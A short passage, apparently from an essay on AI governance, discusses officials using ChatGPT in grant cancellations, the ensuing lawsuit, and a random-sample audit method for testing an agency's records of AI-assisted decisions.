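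A dossier would not have prevented the grant cancellations either, because Fox was not following any approved process. It might have shortened the lawsuit. Once the plaintiffs had shown that officials used ChatGPT, the lack of any testing would have counted against the government without a dispute over what the prompt meant. But the plaintiffs would still have had to discover that use first, and the government's 27 documents contained no sign of it.

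To test an agency's records, auditors could pick 50 closed cases at random, ask the agency to reconstruct each decision from its files, and compare the result with the letter the person received. If, in ten of those cases, the agency cannot say which version of the model it used or what the caseworker saw, a court has little reason to defer to its documentation, however long it is.
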